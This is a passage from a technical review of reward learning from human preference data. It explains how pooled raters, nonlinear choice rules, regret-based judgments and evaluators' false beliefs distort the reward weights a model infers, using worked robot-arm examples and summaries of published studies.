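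Movva and colleagues corrected the ranking by reversing the unsafe votes instead of adding a term to the regression. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the scores of 16 of the 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points. Reversing votes replaces the raters' judgment with the researchers', so it needs a stronger justification than style control, which keeps every vote and estimates what the result would be if the answers had the same style. Evidence that the chosen answers were harmful could provide that justification.

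### One rater with two tastes, or two raters

The raters discussed so far differ from the developer but not from each other. When raters disagree with each other, their pooled votes can appear to show a preference that none of them has.

Suppose two raters have opposite linear preferences about length. For the first, every extra 100 words adds 1 to an answer's reward, and for the second it subtracts 0.25. If each casts half the votes, a 200-word answer beats a 100-word answer 58% of the time, and a 600-word answer beats the 100-word answer only 61% of the time. The developer might conclude that people have a threshold, liking the first extra 100 words and hardly caring about the rest. In fact, the first rater almost always picks the 600-word answer and the second usually rejects it. Comparing a 500-word answer with a 600-word answer would reveal the mistake, because a single rater with a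 threshold at 200 words would be indifferent between them, but these two raters together pick the 600-word answer 58% of the time.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, study a harder case, in which each rater has a favourite value and likes an option less the farther it is from it. In their example, one person likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. A program that assumes a single rater learns to serve them both lukewarm coffee.

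The same thing can happen with the length of an answer. Suppose one rater gives short, medium and long answers rewards of 0, −1 and −4, and another gives them −4, −1 and 0. These two can be compared with a single person who likes short and long answers equally and gives medium ones a reward 1 lower.

| Comparison | One person who likes both extremes | Fan of short answers | Fan of long answers | The two fans pooled |
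|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short preferred to medium | 73% | 73% | 5% | 39% |
| Long preferred to medium | 73% | 5% | 73% | 39% |
| Short preferred to long | 50% | 98% | 2% | 50% |

People who favour short or long answers only mildly prefer their favourite length to medium, but strongly prefer medium to the opposite extreme. Medium therefore wins 61% of the pooled votes against either alternative. A Bradley-Terry model fits the last column perfectly by giving medium answers a reward 0.45 higher than the others. To the developer, the votes would look like those of one person who mildly prefers medium answers, and no test of fit on these three comparisons could reveal that they came from people with opposing tastes.

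If the chatbot must give everyone the same answer, a medium one may be a reasonable compromise, because each fan loses 1, while with a short or long answer one of them loses 4. These losses are avoidable if the chatbot can recognise who is asking. A medium answer would also be a poor choice for the person who likes both short and long answers.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same pattern with language models. They trained one model on sentences of up to 20 *tokens* (words or parts of words) and another on sentences of 30 to 50, and used both as artificial raters. A third model, trained on their pooled choices, produced medium-length sentences much more often than either rater did. When the researchers instead simulated a single rater who liked both short and long sentences, the trained model produced both.

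A developer can tell these cases apart by recording who cast each vote. If each person compares short and long answers several times, someone who likes both will keep changing her mind, whereas someone who prefers one length will nearly always choose it. This is harder without such records. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two raters in the small coffee example without knowing who had made which choice, but the same approach failed with the language models.

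### Weights for each person

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, record who cast each vote and give every rater their own weights. The reward for person h is

R_h = w_h · φ(prompt, answer).

This is still a linear reward, but a neural network learns the features φ from all the raters' votes. Raters share these features and differ only in their weights w_h. To add a new rater, the program keeps the features fixed and uses logistic regression to fit the rater's weights from a few comparisons. A rater who prefers short answers and one who prefers long answers can have opposite weights on the same length feature. Someone who likes both very short and very long answers needs a feature that is high for both, which the network can also learn.

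To test the method, the researchers simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They gave the program the votes but not the properties, and it learned 32 features of its own. It then predicted the choices of 500 new raters from ten comparisons by each.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 62.6% |
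| Features learned from pooled votes, with new weights for each person | 62.9% |
| Features and weights learned with raters identified | 70.5% |

Individual weights alone made almost no difference, as the second row shows. If half the raters like long answers and half like short ones, length does not help predict the pooled votes, so training on those votes does little to make a network represent length. The program therefore needs each rater's identity both when it learns the features and when it fits the weights.

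Barreto and colleagues also gave the ten comparisons to two language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and asked them to predict the person's next choice. Both did little better than chance. A more flexible network, which combined the personal parameters with the features nonlinearly, scored 55.4% with ten comparisons and only 57.1% with 100. With so few comparisons, the simpler linear form probably works better again.

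The simulated raters made this test easier than one with human raters, because they added up their likes and dislikes exactly as the method assumes and never contradicted themselves. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced them with reward models that other developers had trained on human votes. The method matched or significantly beat the single reward in most cases. But each of those reward models already averages many people's preferences, and the researchers kept only the examples on which more than two models differed from the majority.

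More votes from the same raters cannot fully replace more raters. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training votes and its error across the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound levels off above zero however many votes each rater casts. For a fixed total number of votes, it is lowest when every vote comes from a new rater. But learning a person's weights requires several votes from that person, so developers have to balance the number of raters against the number of votes from each.

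There is less evidence from real people, and it suggests smaller gains. Movva and colleagues fitted separate weights for raters in Community Alignment and found that the raters disagreed most about paragraphs versus bullet points. Most preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Fitting each person's weight on this one feature to 16 of their conversations raised the AUC on their other votes by up to 1.1%. Personalizing more weights might help more, but the researchers had too few votes per person to estimate many at once.

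Individual weights also don't remove preferences that the developer considers unintended. A rater who votes for answers that agree with her will get a positive weight on agreement, and a chatbot trained with that weight will agree with her more often. Barreto and colleagues warn that personalisation could reinforce people's existing views in this way. Movva and colleagues therefore personalised only the formatting in their test and left political and other value-laden features at the weights fitted to all raters.

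## The case that people do not add features up

Even when a reward model has the right features, giving each rater their own weights helps only if the rater chooses by adding up weighted features. Psychologists have documented many other ways of choosing. Researchers who think raters choose in these ways keep the features but change how the reward model combines them.

### Rules that a weighted sum cannot copy

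A feature has a *threshold* if it matters only below or only above a certain value. Clearance has one for the evaluator who ignores differences beyond 30 cm. A feature has *diminishing returns* if each extra unit adds less than the last, as when going from 10 to 20 cm of clearance matters more to her than going from 20 to 30 cm. In both cases, she may still accept a close pass if it saves enough time.

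Other people use *non-compensatory* rules, under which a good value on one feature cannot make up for a bad value on another. With a *lexicographic* rule, a person picks the option that is best on the most important feature and looks at the next feature only to break a tie. In *elimination by aspects*, which Amos Tversky described in 1972, the person takes one requirement at a time, such as "at least 30 cm from the laptop", and discards the options that fail it until one remains. The order of the requirements is partly random, but important ones tend to come up early.

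A person who *tallies* counts the features on which each option is better and ignores how much better it is. They therefore prefer an option with two small advantages to an option with one large advantage.

A weighted sum can imitate some of these rules. Suppose an evaluator always picks the path with more clearance and compares times only when the clearances are equal. If the robot records clearance in steps of 10 cm, and no two paths differ by 20 seconds or more, then weights of 1 per 10 cm and −0.04 per second reproduce all her choices, because the difference in time cannot outweigh a 10 cm step. Changing the time weight to −0.01 per second reproduces them too. The first pair of weights implies that she would wait 25 seconds for 10 cm and the second that she would wait 100 seconds, but she would not give up 10 cm to save any amount of time.

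In other cases no weights work. Here are four paths for the mug.

| Path | Clearance | Travel time | Tilt of the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 cm | 6 s | 2° |
| B | 30 cm | 8 s | 4° |
| C | 40 cm | 10 s | 6° |
| D | 35 cm | 5 s | 8° |

An evaluator who eliminates by aspects might have three requirements: at least 30 cm of clearance, at most 8 seconds and at most 5° of tilt. Path B meets all three, and each of the others fails at least one, so she chooses B whatever order she applies them in. But B lies halfway between A and C on every feature, so any weighted sum gives B the average of A's and C's scores and cannot rank it above both.

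Now suppose she chooses whichever path is better on more features. Path A beats B on time and tilt, and B beats C on the same two features. Path C beats D on clearance and tilt, and D beats A on clearance and time. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, and no weighted sum can reproduce that cycle.

These two failures need different remedies. A designer could fix one by giving a path a point for each requirement it meets, which would put B first. But no score, however flexible, can reproduce the tallier's circle, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A.

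### Twenty interviews about kidneys

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public which of two patients should receive a kidney, and why. Each patient's profile listed six features: the years of life the transplant was expected to add, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. Each participant judged three pairs.

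Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or transformed features in some other nonlinear way. Three of them considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One explained that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether one child is left or two. Four participants counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. The interviewers had told everyone that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and these participants apparently took the lower end of that range as the point where waiting becomes dangerous.

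Some of the 20 participants let one feature change the importance of another. Two said that dependents should count only if the dependents or the patient were young. Others came close to lexicographic choice. Eight decided at least one difficult pair by a single prominent feature, often after setting aside features on which the patients hardly differed. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents "only if the first factor is close".

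Four participants gave the patients points. One counted three advantages for the first patient and two for the second, and thought dependents and years of life deserved extra weight. A weighted sum would describe this person's reasoning fairly well.

The interviews show how people explain their decisions, which may differ from how they reach them. Keswani and colleagues described five strategies to participants, including going with one's gut and following if-then rules. Many participants said that adding up priority weights matched their own approach best, although they could give only relative weights. Some also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Two of the three pairs came from an earlier study in which people had found them hard and often changed their answers, so they may have brought out rules that people seldom need.

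Participants decided quickly when every feature they cared about favoured the same patient. A tallier, a lexicographic chooser and someone adding up weights would all pick that patient, so a linear model would predict the choice whichever of these rules the participant used.

### Letting the reward bend

If the reward is not a linear function of the features, a designer can use a method that learns the function's shape from the evaluator's answers. One such method uses a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole functions. A linear method starts with a probability distribution over a few weights, whereas a Gaussian process starts with one over the rewards of all possible paths and is updated after each answer.

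The designer supplies a *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the rewards of two paths should be related based on the paths' similarity. A common kernel is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the two paths' feature values and ℓ is a length chosen by the designer. With ℓ set to 10 cm, the correlation between rewards is 0.61 for clearances of 20 and 30 cm, and 0.14 for 20 and 40 cm. If the evaluator prefers 30 cm to 20 cm, the program raises its estimate at 30 cm and, by less, at nearby clearances. After enough answers from someone who stops caring beyond 30 cm, the estimated curve rises to about 30 cm and then levels off, even though the designer didn't specify a threshold. If the kernel compares paths on all their features together, the curve for clearance can also depend on speed.

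Bıyık, Huynh, Kochenderfer and Sadigh (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, learned rewards of this kind from comparisons alone. Flexible rewards usually need a lot of data, so their system chose its own queries. They concluded from simulations and a user study that it can learn expressive rewards for robots efficiently. Katz and colleagues point out that the method still relies on hand-designed features.

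Katz and colleagues kept the weighted sum and had a neural network learn one more feature for it:

reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄ + w₅φ_net.

The first four features were hand-designed measures of lane keeping, speed, heading and distance from another car. The network received the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other car, from which it could build thresholds and interactions that the hand-designed features lacked. The researchers trained it separately for each of 15 drivers on 70 of that driver's 100 comparisons, and used the other 30 to choose among 40 attempts.

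They then tested both versions of the reward on 75 new comparisons per driver. The learned feature improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. A 2% gain on 75 questions is only one or two answers, so the smallest gains mean little individually. But chance alone would very rarely produce gains for 14 of 15 drivers. The gains were largest for drivers whom the hand-designed features had described poorly. The one driver who did not benefit already had the highest accuracy without the learned feature.

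The learned features show where the original ones had the wrong shape. The hand-designed heading feature penalised driving backwards more than driving sideways. For one driver, the learned feature peaked at straight ahead and fell quickly to its lowest value on either side, as if any large deviation were equally bad. The same driver appeared to like being just to the left of the other car. The learned feature could not distinguish being in front from being behind, however flexible its shape, because the network's input included only the distance between the cars. When the researchers added an input for whether the cars were drawing apart, they found that the driver preferred to be in front.

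Adding a flexible feature also makes the other weights harder to interpret. For a few drivers, the learned feature favoured turning right, and a high weight on the hand-designed heading feature cancelled this out. Anyone looking only at that weight would overestimate how much those drivers cared about heading.

### Assuming only that more is never worse

Kitch and Shah's assumption leaves room for thresholds, diminishing returns and interactions. Their method fits a function f that never falls as a feature rises (a *monotone*, or isotonic, function) to the ratings, and also fits a straight-line function g. It chooses both to minimise

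average of (f(x) − rating)² + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))².

The first term measures how badly f fits the ratings. The second measures how far f is from a weighted sum, and λ sets the penalty for that distance. At λ = 0, f can be any monotone function, and at λ = ∞, it must be a weighted sum.

Suppose the evaluator with the 30 cm threshold gives one rating at each of five clearances. Her true rating is 3 at every clearance of 30 cm or more, but she is a little inconsistent.

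| Clearance | Her rating | Fit with λ = 0 | Fit with λ = 1 | Fit with λ = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| 20 cm | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.94 |
| 30 cm | 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 2.40 |
| 40 cm | 3.4 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 2.86 |
| 50 cm | 2.6 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 3.32 |

Her rating drops from 40 cm to 50 cm. A monotone function cannot reproduce this drop, so the fit with λ = 0 replaces both ratings with their average. This happens to recover her true preference here, but with other errors it could have fitted the noise. Pulling the fit towards a line protects against this when there are few ratings.

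The program chooses λ by *cross-validation*. It fits the function to three quarters of the ratings with each of 20 values of λ, including zero and infinity, and keeps the value that best predicts the remaining quarter. It then refits the function to all the ratings with that value. In Kitch and Shah's simulations, the program chose a value other than zero or infinity about half the time.

The method has two proven guarantees. If the evaluator's preferences are linear, its worst-case error is at most a constant multiple of linear regression's, and the multiple does not grow with the number of ratings or features. If the preferences are only monotone, the error still shrinks to zero as ratings accumulate, provided that every combination of feature values has some chance of appearing. But the bound on this error shrinks slowly, in proportion to N^(−1/d) for N ratings and d features, apart from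 logarithmic factors. Halving it takes about 4 times as many ratings with two features, 64 times as many with six and 1,024 times as many with ten. A particular evaluator's preferences may be easier to learn than this bound suggests.

The simulations used two features scored from 1 to 5, which allows only 25 combinations. In one set, the true overall score followed the worst feature, so improving the better one did not raise it. The average error of linear regression was about 1.2 times that of the monotone method with 50 ratings, and more than 13 times with 1,000, because the linear model had stopped improving at around 400. When the true preferences were linear, the two methods had similar errors even with 50 ratings, so the monotone method's extra flexibility added little error with two features.

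Hotel ratings on Tripadvisor are a harder test, with six features (value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality) and 15,625 possible combinations. The method learned to predict a guest's overall rating from these features, using 332,349 reviews written in 2019. Kitch and Shah separated the error into an *irreducible* part, which remains even with the monotone function that best fits the test reviews, and a *reducible* part, which is the rest.

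| Mean squared error, in stars squared | Linear regression | Monotone method |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.245 | 0.217 |
| Irreducible | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Reducible | 0.041 | 0.013 |

The reducible error fell by 69%, the largest improvement among the four groups of reviews. But most of the total error was noise, and the typical prediction was still wrong by about half a star. If anything, the 69% understates the improvement, because the benchmark function was fitted to the test reviews, including some of their noise. This makes both methods' reducible errors look larger by the same amount.

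The fitted curves differ from straight lines in a way that makes sense for hotels. When the other ratings are 3 stars, raising service from 1 to 2 stars improves the overall rating noticeably, while raising it from 4 to 5 has almost no effect. A single weight on service could not express this difference, which would be useful to a designer who wanted to know what guests care about but would add little for a booking site that only wanted to predict ratings.

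Academic reviewers showed the opposite pattern. In 75,859 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. One more point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other scores were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. Cross-validation selected λ = 0, and the purely linear model predicted held-out reviews worst.

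This is strong evidence against a linear model of those ratings, but weaker evidence against a linear reward learned from comparisons. Suppose each reviewer takes a weighted sum of the three scores, then converts it to an overall rating that rises faster near the top. One more point on any criterion would raise the rating more for a strong paper than for a weak one, even though the reviewer still ranked papers by the weighted sum. Asking reviewers to compare pairs of papers would show whether they combine the criteria nonlinearly or only use the rating scale unevenly, because comparisons don't use the scale.

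The data also combine many people, so a curve fitted to thousands of hotel guests need not describe any one of them.

### Editing each feature before comparing

Cousins and colleagues model one person at a time and try to follow the steps that people report. Their model first edits each feature, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some", shrinking large values, or ignoring the feature. It then uses a fixed rule, such as Bradley-Terry, to compare the edited features. The model learns these edits from the person's answers.

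Cousins and colleagues derive this two-stage form from axioms about choice. Swapping the order of two options must not change which one the person picks. The chances of preferring A to B and B to C must determine the chance of preferring A to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for example, if the first two chances are both 73%, the third is 88%. A technical condition requires that, for any probability between 0 and 1, each option has a rival it beats with that probability. They prove that a person who satisfies these axioms acts as if each option had a single score and an S-shaped curve turned score differences into probabilities.

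Under an additional axiom, the effect of changing two features at once on the person's choice must follow from the effects of changing each one separately. The score is then a sum of curves, one for each feature. If every curve is a straight line and the S-shape is logistic, the result is the linear reward model that this literature usually starts from.

Someone who follows that axiom can't care about dependents only when the patient is young. In a looser version, the designer chooses some *condition features*, and the program learns a separate set of curves for each of their values. If age is a condition feature, the curve for dependents can rise for young patients and stay flat for old ones.

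The researchers tested the model on answers from 55 people in two earlier kidney studies, most of whom gave more than 300 answers. They also simulated five decision-makers who used rules taken from interviews by Keswani and colleagues. One gave a patient a point for having any dependents, a point for waiting more than six years and a point for being the patient who would gain more years of life. The researchers trained the model on 70% of each person's answers and used it to predict the rest.

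| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated rule users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Sum of smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model was no more accurate than the linear one in the first study and 1 percentage point more accurate in the second, while accuracy varied between people by about 5 points. For the simulated rule users, it was 4 points more accurate. Either these 55 people relied on rules less than the simulated ones did, or the questions did not reveal their reliance on rules. All four features in the first study took only three values, such as 0, 1 or 2 dependents. A straight line can misplace only the middle of three values, so a better-fitting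 curve could improve the predictions only a little.

Trees and general neural networks were no better than the linear model on real people either. A decision tree splits each person's few hundred answers into ever smaller groups, so each split relies on fewer answers. The two-stage model limits this problem by requiring each curve to only rise or only fall, and by using at most one condition feature.

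When the two models predict equally well, the case for the two-stage model depends on its curves. In the curves for one participant in the first study, the change from 0 to 1 dependent had much more influence than the change from 1 to 2, and years of life mattered only when the patient had no dependents. The linear model also showed that dependents mattered a lot, but it could not represent either detail. For this person, the linear model was 76% accurate and the two-stage model 78%, with a margin of 4 or 5 points on each, so the predictions hardly favour either account, and nobody asked the participant which was right. Cousins and colleagues could check the curves only for the simulated decision-makers, where the program recovered thresholds such as the six-year wait. They say that the model's readability still needs testing with users.

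The program did no better than the linear model for one of the five simulated decision-makers, who picked whichever patient was better on more features. This is the same tallying rule that gave the evaluator circular preferences among paths A to D. The model's axioms exclude circular preferences, so no editing would let it match a pure tallier exactly.

### The price of a flexible shape

The most obvious drawback is the number of answers needed. The two-stage model learned from well over 200 answers per person, the driving study used 100 per driver, and the hotel study used hundreds of thousands from the public. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may be willing to answer only ten questions, which is hardly enough to learn weights, let alone curves. But simple curves are not necessarily worse than weights on small samples. Cousins and colleagues varied the number of training answers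 from 10 to 100 and found that their model reached high accuracy with fewer answers than the others did. Its advantage was clearest for the simulated rule users.

Modeling interactions between features requires more answers from evaluators than fitting a separate curve for each feature. With six features at five levels each, separate curves require estimating 24 steps, while a model that lets every feature interact with every other may need to learn about all 15,625 combinations. A designer who suspects one particular interaction, such as clearance mattering more at high speed, can get by with many fewer answers by adding that interaction as a condition and keeping the rest of the model additive.

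Readability declines in the same order. Weights fit in a list, and a person can look through ten curves. Kitch and Shah acknowledge that a monotone function of several features has nothing equivalent to a weight, and that people without technical training may have no reason to trust it. They offer two substitutes. One is to plot a single feature while holding the others fixed, as they did for hotel service, but the curve may change when the others are fixed at different values. The other is the *Shapley value*, which averages how much a feature improves predictions when added to every possible subset of the others. For the conference reviews, contribution provided 47% of the predictive power, which measures how useful the contribution score is for predicting the overall rating, not how much soundness a reviewer would trade for contribution.

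Flexible models also differ in what they predict beyond the familiar range, where the robot kept moving the mug farther from the laptop under the linear reward. For a combination that the evaluator has not rated, the monotone method predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest values consistent with her other ratings, and never more than the highest value it has already fitted. The predicted reward therefore gives the robot no reason to leave the familiar range, even when an unfamiliar path would be better. When cross-validation selects the pure linear model, however, the method extends the line instead, up to the top of the rating scale.

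Far from the data, a Gaussian process with the kernel described above returns to its starting estimate, and its uncertainty is high. A designer can program the robot to ask a question when that happens. A neural network has no such measure of uncertainty by default. Katz and colleagues limited their learned feature to values between −1 and 1, so that it could not add unlimited reward, and then looked for each driver's best path among 10,000 candidates. With the hand-designed features alone, almost every driver got the same path. With the learned feature the paths differed, and all but one stayed on the road and avoided the other car. The exception was the path for the driver whose answers the original features had predicted best, which became unsafe when the learned feature was added.

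### Evaluators who break the looser assumptions

Each of these models drops part of the weighted sum and keeps the rest.

| Model | Do features add? | Does each feature always push the same way? | Does each option have one score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted sum plus a learned feature | Only the named features | Only the named features | Yes |
| Gaussian process | No | No | Yes |
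| Monotone regression | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two-stage model, as tested | Yes, for each value of the condition feature | Yes, for each value of the condition feature | Yes |

An evaluator who prefers a middle value of a feature violates monotonicity. In the kidney interviews, for example, one of the patients was underweight. If someone would rather give the kidney to a patient of normal weight than to an underweight or obese one, their preference rises with weight and then falls. A monotone model would flatten part of that curve. The designer can recode weight as distance from normal, but only if they know that the middle is best and roughly where it lies. A Gaussian process could find the peak without recoding, given enough answers on both sides of it.

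The two-stage program can at least learn from the answers whether a feature is good or bad, while monotone regression requires the designer to specify this beforehand. That is easy for a hotel's cleanliness but harder for working hours after a transplant. Most of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed wanted to ignore working hours, and a few saw them as a sign of a better life.

No model in the table can represent an evaluator who does not give each option a single score. Seven of the 20 interviewees ignored features on which the two patients differed only slightly. One of them might, for example, ignore any difference of four years of life or less and then choose the patient with more dependents.

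| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 17 | 1 |
| Z | 14 | 2 |

This person picks Y over X and Z over Y because the years are close in both pairs, so the person chooses by dependents. X and Z differ by six years, so the person picks X over Z. These choices form a cycle, although each follows from a rule that most people would find reasonable. Keswani and colleagues did not test whether any participant would choose this way, and a person who noticed the cycle might want to revise one of the choices.

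Another participant gave more weight to waiting time in the third pair than in the second, because the patients in the third pair were more alike in other respects. The weight again depends on which patients are being compared, so a more flexible curve for waiting time would not capture it. The model has to represent how the person compares two options as well as what each option is worth.

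## The case that the fault lies in how people choose, not in what they value

Suppose an evaluator adds up features as the linear model assumes, with a weight of −0.25 per second. The robot shows her two paths with equal clearance, one taking 6 seconds and the other 10. The fast path is better by 1, so she should pick it 73% of the time. But she wrongly believes that the arm spills coffee on one fast trip in five. She gives a spill a weight of −10, so she subtracts 2 from the fast path and picks it only 27% of the time. The program correctly assumes that the arm never spills, so it infers a weight of +0.25 per second, as if she preferred slower paths.

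A more flexible reward model would make this worse. A Gaussian process could learn the exact shape of her apparent liking for slow trips, and the robot would keep making slow trips after she found out that it doesn't spill. Some researchers therefore look for the fault in the choice rule. In their view, the reward may well be a weighted sum, and a richer reward model would only encode people's errors of judgment as values. Inattention to single features is one such error, and four others push the inferred weights in different directions.

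### Judging a clip by where it leads

Robots often show people short clips instead of whole trips. Applied to clips, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people compare the rewards collected during each one, known as its *partial return*:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum of rewards in A − sum of rewards in B).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a car speeding towards a brick wall in a clip that ends just before the crash. Its partial return is higher than that of a car that scrapes the wall while steering clear of a crash, though most people would prefer the second clip. They propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

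regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the total reward still available from a position if the robot acts as well as it can from there. The choice rule becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A).

Suppose the mug is on its way to a coaster. The evaluator's reward is −1 for each second of the trip and another −0.5 for each second spent close to the laptop. The best route takes 6 seconds, one of them close to the laptop, so V(start) is −6.5. She compares two clips of 2 seconds each.

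| | Towards the coaster | Away from the coaster |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds close to the laptop | 1 | 0 |
| Partial return | −2.5 | −2 |
| Best total from the end of the clip | −4 | −8.5 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

She has a 38% chance of picking the clip that moves towards the coaster if she compares partial returns, and a 98% chance if she compares regrets.

A program that assumes partial return can attribute the 98% only to the one difference it measures, the second spent close to the laptop, so it gives closeness a weight of +4 instead of −0.5. Progress towards the coaster acts like an omitted feature, and the weights shift in favour of whatever tends to accompany progress. On this desk the laptop is beside the quickest route, so the robot infers that she likes closeness to the laptop. If the quickest route led away from the laptop, the robot would instead overestimate her concern about closeness.

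Under partial return, her answer cannot reveal the weight on time, because both clips last 2 seconds. If the inferred weight happened to be +1 per second, the robot would do best by never delivering the mug. Under the regret rule, the time cost does affect her answer, because it determines how bad it is to end up farther from the coaster. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based answers about every possible pair of clips identify a reward with the right best behaviour, and that answers based on partial return may not.

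An experiment then tested which rule describes people better. Fifty people learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, with 50 points for reaching the destination, a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep and small gains or losses for coins, roadblocks and road surfaces. They gave 1,812 answers about pairs of clips. The average prediction error, measured as negative log-likelihood, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. The partial-return rule typically gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 54%, and the regret rule 57%. Regret describes the answers better, but it leaves most of their variation unexplained.

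With 90 answers or fewer, rewards learned under the regret rule led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the partial-return rule, but with 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had also added some pairs of clips to help the partial-return rule, which otherwise led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

Yet many successful systems assume partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. A program that can assign a separate number to every move in every position does not have to penalise the laptop to explain people's answers. When those answers are based on regret, the program learns each move's *optimal advantage*, which is zero for the best move and negative for the others. In the coaster example, moving towards the coaster gets 0 and moving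 away gets −2 per second. A robot that treats these numbers as rewards still behaves well, because the best move in each position has the highest number.

But the numbers are specific to that desk. If someone moves the coaster, a robot using them still heads for its old position, whereas a robot using the evaluator's real reward would take the mug to the new one. Estimation errors can also give a positive total to a loop that starts and ends in the same place, and the robot can then collect more by circling than by delivering the coffee. Knox and colleagues recommend taking the move with the highest learned advantage in each position, which avoids adding up the numbers.

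### False beliefs about the robot

To judge regret correctly, a person has to know what the robot could still achieve from each position. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop that requirement. They assume that people add the rewards in a clip to the reward they themselves expect afterwards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same rule:

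P(A preferred to B) = σ([rewards in A + expected reward after A] − [rewards in B + expected reward after B]).

Marklund and Van Roy show that, under this rule, a program can recover the person's goals whatever the person believes about the future. For example, if two clips end in the same position, the person expects the same future reward after both, so that reward cancels and the person's answer depends only on what happened during the clips. The regret rule lacks this property because it relies on the person having correct beliefs.

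A person can also be wrong about what the robot can do. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that slips on hardwood and gets stuck. If it sensibly avoids a living room with a hardwood floor, an owner who doesn't know about the problem will give it a low rating. Gong and Zhang try to infer the owner's weights and beliefs together. They assume that she works out how the robot should behave, given what she wants and what she thinks it can do, and then rates it by how closely its behavior matches.

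The first simulation was of a person who thought that the robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. The program recovered rewards at a distance of 12.2 from the true ones, compared with 26.7 for a version that assumed the person's beliefs were correct. That version's estimates moved towards the opposite of the true preferences.

Gong and Zhang then showed people a robot fetching coffee, sometimes in the rain. The robot could carry an umbrella to stay dry, but might then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and another saw a mobile robot make the same deliveries. People thought the humanoid was more likely than the mobile robot to spill when using the umbrella, although the researchers had made it less likely to. They also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 on a five-point scale, against 2.83 for the mobile robot). From the ratings, the program that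 allowed for false beliefs correctly inferred more concern for the humanoid, while the version that assumed correct beliefs inferred more concern for the mobile robot.

Only 12 people per robot gave usable answers. The comparison tests the order of two group averages, not any individual's weights. The beliefs also varied with the robot's appearance, which could affect ratings in other ways.

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that beliefs change feedback. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, recruited 211 people for a navigation task on a grid. They first gave participants an understanding of how the grid worked, then changed that understanding with written instructions. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, indicated that participants' understanding of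 the grid influenced their feedback. The result held for comparisons, for corrections to the robot's path and for decisions to switch the robot off, and it did not depend on how the grid looked. Because Shaheen and colleagues created the beliefs, the trial doesn't show how often people hold false beliefs when giving feedback to a real robot.

In general, a false belief shifts the inferred weight by the value of the imagined consequence. The evaluator who feared spills imagined a loss of 2 from saving 4 seconds, or 0.5 per second, which is the gap between her true weight of −0.25 and the inferred +0.25. An evaluator who overestimated the benefits of speed would seem more impatient than she was.

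### Options the evaluator never considered

When a person demonstrates a path, the program has to guess what else she could have demonstrated. The usual rule makes the probability of a demonstration c depend on the whole set C of alternatives:

P(c) = e^(βR(c)) / (sum of e^(βR) over every option in C).

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she considered both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The inferred weights shift towards the features that distinguish the options she noticed from those she missed.

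The program can even infer a weight with the wrong sign. Suppose a stiff joint limits an evaluator to guiding the mug past the laptop at either 5 cm or 10 cm. She wants it far away, so she chooses 10 cm. The program has two candidate weights, +1 and −1 per 10 cm of clearance, and initially assigns them equal probability.

| Clearances the program thinks were possible | Belief that she wants the mug far away |
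|---|---|
| 5 and 10 cm (correct) | 62% |
| 10, 30 and 50 cm | 2% |
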